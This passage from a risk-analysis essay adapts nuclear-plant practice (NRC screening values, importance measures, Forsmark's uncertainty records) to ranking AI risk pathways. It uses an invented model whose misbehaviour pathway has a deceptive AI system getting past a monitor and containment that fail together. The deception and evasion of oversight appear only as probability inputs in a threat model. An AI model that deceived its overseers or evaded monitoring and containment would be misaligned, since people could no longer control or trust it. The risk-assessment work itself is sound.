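For example, carefully estimating the probability of one human error can require interviews, walk-throughs and simulator sessions. A draft of the NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis* (2005) recommends using screening values for the first calculation, provided that each value is higher than a detailed assessment would give and the analyst allows for one mistake making another more likely.

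For mistakes made before an accident, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position after a test, NRC staff recommend a minimum screening probability of 0.01 for one mistake and 0.005 for several combined in the same accident sequence. Without the second minimum, three mistakes at 0.01 each would multiply to one in a million, and the software might discard the sequence before anyone looked at it.

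After screening, the analyst assesses at least the significant contributors in detail. For human error in fires, the NRC and EPRI added a method called scoping between screening and detailed analysis. The screening value for some human actions is 1.0 or 0.1, which is high enough to show whether the action could matter at all.

American plants build their models to an industry standard, most recently ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). NRC staff describe an early edition as requiring a systematic process for estimating human error probabilities. Its requirements cover when screening values are good enough, when an estimate needs detailed analysis, how mistakes depend on each other, and whether the results are reasonable. The standard also requires analysts to solve the model with high human error probabilities, so that the software's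 cut-off does not remove combinations of mistakes.

In its 2020 guide to using the standard, the NRC defines "significant" numerically:

- An accident sequence is significant if it contributes more than 1% of the risk from its type of hazard, or if it is among the largest sequences that together make up 95%.
- A basic event or other contributor is significant if its FV is above 0.005 or its RAW is above 2.

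These scores come from a model that still contains screening values, so one round of refinement is not enough. In the invented model, tripling pathway C's inputs makes the total 4.25 times too high. A factor with a true FV of 0.02 that appears only in other pathways would then score 0.0047 and miss the FV cut-off. It would meet the cut-off again once the analyst had refined pathway C.

Sparre and Authén (2019), in *Challenges in Risk Informed Decision Making*, describe a more thorough process at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. Analysts there keep a database of every known source of uncertainty and record whether each one probably makes the risk estimate too high or too low, and by how much. They review the list for each new use of the model. If the importance scores of significant events change too much, they update the model. They try a simple correction first, then a detailed one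 if the simple one is too conservative.

One of Sparre and Authén's examples shows why Forsmark's analysts watch importance scores as well as the total estimated core damage frequency. A plant model assumed that batteries would never help to start standby pumps, because they might be flat by the time the pumps were needed. The assumption barely changed the estimated frequency, but it made the importance scores for the plant's power sources unrealistic.

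### Why this works with upper bounds

Suppose every unrefined estimate is at least as high as the true value, and every refined estimate is exactly right. The analyst refines whichever item is at the top, ranks the items again, and stops when the top item is one that has already been refined. Write t for a true value and u for the current estimate. If the top item is m, then for any other item j:

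tₘ = uₘ ≥ uⱼ ≥ tⱼ

Item m is therefore the largest, however rough the estimates below it are. Similarly, if the top three items are all refined, they are the three largest and in the right order. The analyst never has to study items whose estimates are below the largest true value, because they cannot reach the top.

In the invented model, suppose that misuse is well studied, the analyst has tripled all of pathway C's inputs, and the probability of theft has been doubled to 0.02 as a precaution.

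| Stage | A: misuse | B: stolen weights | C: misbehaviour | Top item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.0010 | 0.0008 | 0.0054 | C |
| Containment refined from 0.30 to 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 | 0.0018 | C |
| Monitor refined from 0.30 to 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | A |

Misuse now ranks first with a refined estimate, so it is the largest risk. The analyst did not need to refine the probability of misbehaviour or theft. The order of B and C is still unknown because both estimates are too high by unknown amounts.

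Refining the containment estimate alone did not change the order, so an analyst who judged each study by its immediate effect might have stopped too early. Under the rule, the analyst would keep refining, because C still ranked first and still contained rough inputs.

The upper bound has to hold for the whole pathway, and setting each input high doesn't guarantee that. In the earlier example of an AI system that might be skilled at deception, the monitor and the containment fail together 6.8% of the time. If the analyst doubles each one's average failure probability to 20% and multiplies the two, the result is 4%. Pathway C then comes to 0.0008, below misuse at 0.001, and the analyst stops refining the estimate. Pathway C's true value is 0.00135, so it should have ranked first.

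The NRC draft's minimum for several mistakes is meant to prevent this. The draft assumes a factor of 0.5 for a second mistake that depends strongly on the first. If the analyst used 0.20 for the monitor and 0.5 for the containment, the estimate for pathway C would be 0.002, and the analyst would examine it more closely.

The argument also works for FV rankings, because the pathway totals behind FV can only rise when an input rises. It doesn't work for RAW rankings, where a cautious estimate can lower a factor's rank, as it did with the containment, and keep the factor from being studied.

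### Why it fails with best guesses

A best guess can be too low, which may keep an item from ever reaching the top of the ranking. Suppose the developer guesses that the misuse safeguard fails 0.5% of the time, when the true rate is 5%, and also overestimates pathway C by a factor of four.

| Pathway | True value | First guess | After refinement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: misuse | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 (never studied) |
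| B: stolen weights | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| C: misbehaviour | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| Total | 0.0016 | 0.0013 | 0.0007 |

The analyst refines C, then B, and stops with B ranked first. Misuse ranks last, although it is actually the largest risk. The estimated total was also closer to the truth before the analyst refined anything.

Refining only the largest estimates can distort a ranking even if the guesses are equally likely to be too high or too low, because the largest estimates tend to be overestimates. Suppose ten pathways each have a true probability of 0.001, and the analyst's guesses are three times too high for five of them and three times too low for the rest. The estimated total is 67% too high. If the analyst then corrects only the top five, the other five remain too low, so the total becomes 33% too low and the top five appear three times as large as the others, although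 all ten are equal.

Refinement can also raise an estimate. Sparre and Authén point out that a deeper fire analysis reveals more ways for damaged circuits to trigger equipment by mistake, which raises the calculated risk. If analysts study only the top items, they may add newly discovered failures to those items while leaving similar failures elsewhere uncounted.

### What to refine in an AI risk model

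AI risk models mostly use best guesses, so the upper-bound argument rarely applies to them. SaferAI's cyber models and the bowtie model of losing control start from most likely values. Human experts estimated AI's effects for only one of SaferAI's nine scenarios, ransomware, and some of their estimates were much higher than the language model's. A low rank among the other eight scenarios is therefore weak evidence that a scenario is unimportant.

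One remedy is to use each item's plausible upper value, instead of its best guess, to choose what to study. In the example above, if the guess of 0.005 for the safeguard has an error factor of 10, its 95th percentile is 0.05. That puts misuse at 0.001, high enough for the analyst to study it. But if an overconfident expert chose an error factor of 3, the upper value for misuse would be only 0.0003, and the analyst would still miss it.

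Even well-calibrated upper values are sometimes too low. If eight unrefined pathways have independent errors, there is a 34% chance that at least one is above its 95th percentile. That changes which pathway ranks first only if the pathway is also larger than the current leader, but the ranking is no longer guaranteed.

The upper values for SaferAI's scenarios would have to be very high. To allow for the worst case calculated earlier for the language model's underestimates, an analyst would have to keep considering every scenario within a factor of 37 of the highest-ranked one. A short human review of all eight scenarios would probably be more useful than a long study of the one that currently ranks highest.

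Consistency checks can find underestimates with little effort. NRC staff suggest listing human errors in order of probability and checking that simple, independently verified actions have lower values than complex actions done from memory. They also treat extremely low probabilities as suspect unless the analyst can justify them. An AI modeller could similarly check that amateurs never have a higher chance of success than state hackers against the same target.

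The analyst can also study a few randomly chosen low-ranked items. If one of twenty low-ranked items is badly underestimated, five random checks have only a 25% chance of including it, but they may reveal a general tendency to guess too low.

Which estimates are best to refine also depends on the decision. Zhu (2004), in *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, studied a proposal to let a reactor's cooling pumps stay out of service for 100 hours instead of 25. Two combinations of pumps that could fail from a shared cause had fairly low FV and RAW, but a model that left them out greatly underestimated the added risk from the longer outages.

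### Checks on a published ranking

The NRC calls a change in a model's findings significant if it could change a decision, according to its comments on the standard in a table from Sandia National Laboratories. This is also a good test for a ranking. The checks below use results from the invented model and from earlier examples.

| Check | What to do | What failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
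| Equal caution | Use best estimates throughout and recalculate | Pathway C falls from 79% of the risk to 12.5% |
| Break-even change | Find how far an input must move for the leader to lose first place | Stolen weights overtake misuse if theft is more than 2.5 times as likely, which is within its plausible range |
| Grouping | Combine and split factors in other reasonable ways | In the bowtie model, the 17 barriers overtake the threats when varied together |
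| Second measure | Rank by RAW or Birnbaum importance as well as FV | Misuse leads by FV and theft by RAW |
| Experts | Leave out each expert in turn, change the combining rule or ask another panel | Stolen weights lose first place without the ninth expert |
| Joint failure | Let safeguards fail together | Pathway C overtakes misuse if containment fails more than half the time after the monitor misses something |
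| Removed items | Restore them with high values | A restored item, or a factor that several of them share, moves to the top |

A check can fail even when no one has made a mistake. If FV and RAW rank different factors first, both may be right, and the analyst should explain which measure suits the decision. If the top factor changes when the analyst uses best estimates, the published order mostly reflected uneven caution and shouldn't guide spending.

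The break-even check changes one input at a time, so it can make a ranking look more secure than it is. If only the estimated chance of theft changes, it has to be 2.5 times as high for stolen weights to overtake misuse. But if the estimated chance that harm follows theft is also too low, each estimate needs to rise by only 58%.

Analysts can restore removed items only if someone kept a list of them. NRC staff advise recording every screened-out action and reviewing that record for each new use of the model. For example, analysts often leave out an operator's manual start of a pump after the automatic start fails, because the equipment rarely fails by chance. The NRC warns that this action may become important in a fire model, because the fire can damage the equipment.

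The NRC also expects the reported total from a fire model to include the areas that analysts dropped on numerical grounds, usually with conservative values. AI modellers could likewise add a line for omitted scenarios to their totals. The figure would be rough, but readers could see whether the omissions were large enough to matter.

Nuclear plant owners already have to do some of this checking. If a plant's risk model doesn't meet part of the standard, the NRC asks for a sensitivity study showing that the contributors that matter to the decision stayed the same or were not adversely affected. Publishers of AI risk rankings could attach a similar study to any input they know is weak.

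### Tiers instead of a single list

An ordered list suggests that every place is equally certain. A more accurate report would group the items into tiers, give the chance that each one really outranks the leader, and state where the inputs came from. Suppose the first tier includes the item with the highest median and any other item with at least a 20% chance of being larger. The invented model might then produce the following report, with error factors of 3 for misuse, 15 for stolen weights and 10 for misbehaviour:

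| Tier | Pathway | Median | Mean | Chance of exceeding misuse | Basis of the weakest input | Likely error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Misuse | 0.0010 | 0.00125 | n/a | Safeguard tests | Unknown |
| 1 | Stolen weights | 0.0004 | 0.00155 | 30% | Expert guess about theft | Unknown |
| 2 | Misbehaviour | 0.0002 | 0.00053 | 15% | Untested containment | Too low if defences fail together |

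In the table, misuse ranks first by median and stolen weights rank first by mean, so first place depends on an expert's guess about theft. The table also shows which missing test might move misbehaviour up the ranking. The last column follows Forsmark's practice of recording the direction of each error, so readers can tell whether they can treat an estimate as an upper bound.

The boundary between tiers is still arbitrary. Misbehaviour and stolen weights are in different tiers, but misbehaviour has a 37% chance of being larger. If all three pathways had error factors of 10, misbehaviour would have a 21% chance of exceeding misuse, and all three would be in the first tier. That may reflect the uncertainty accurately, but it doesn't help anyone set priorities. Publishing the probabilities lets readers choose a different boundary, and a developer can choose within a tier by comparing each safeguard's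 cost with the risk it removes.

The calculations take little computing once the inputs have ranges. For 24 risks, one simulation can produce the probabilities for all 276 pairs, including the 23 that compare the leader with the other risks. Most of the work is justifying the ranges and recording the basis for each input. Sparre and Authén blame lack of time, budget and routines for the neglect of uncertainties in a model's assumptions and scope, but they think the work is manageable once an organisation has a routine.

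New expert estimates would cost much more, about $90,000 for all nine scenarios at the price of SaferAI's ransomware exercise. A team without that budget could publish tiers based on its existing ranges, label the guesses, and spend the money it has on refining the inputs that could change what is in the first tier.
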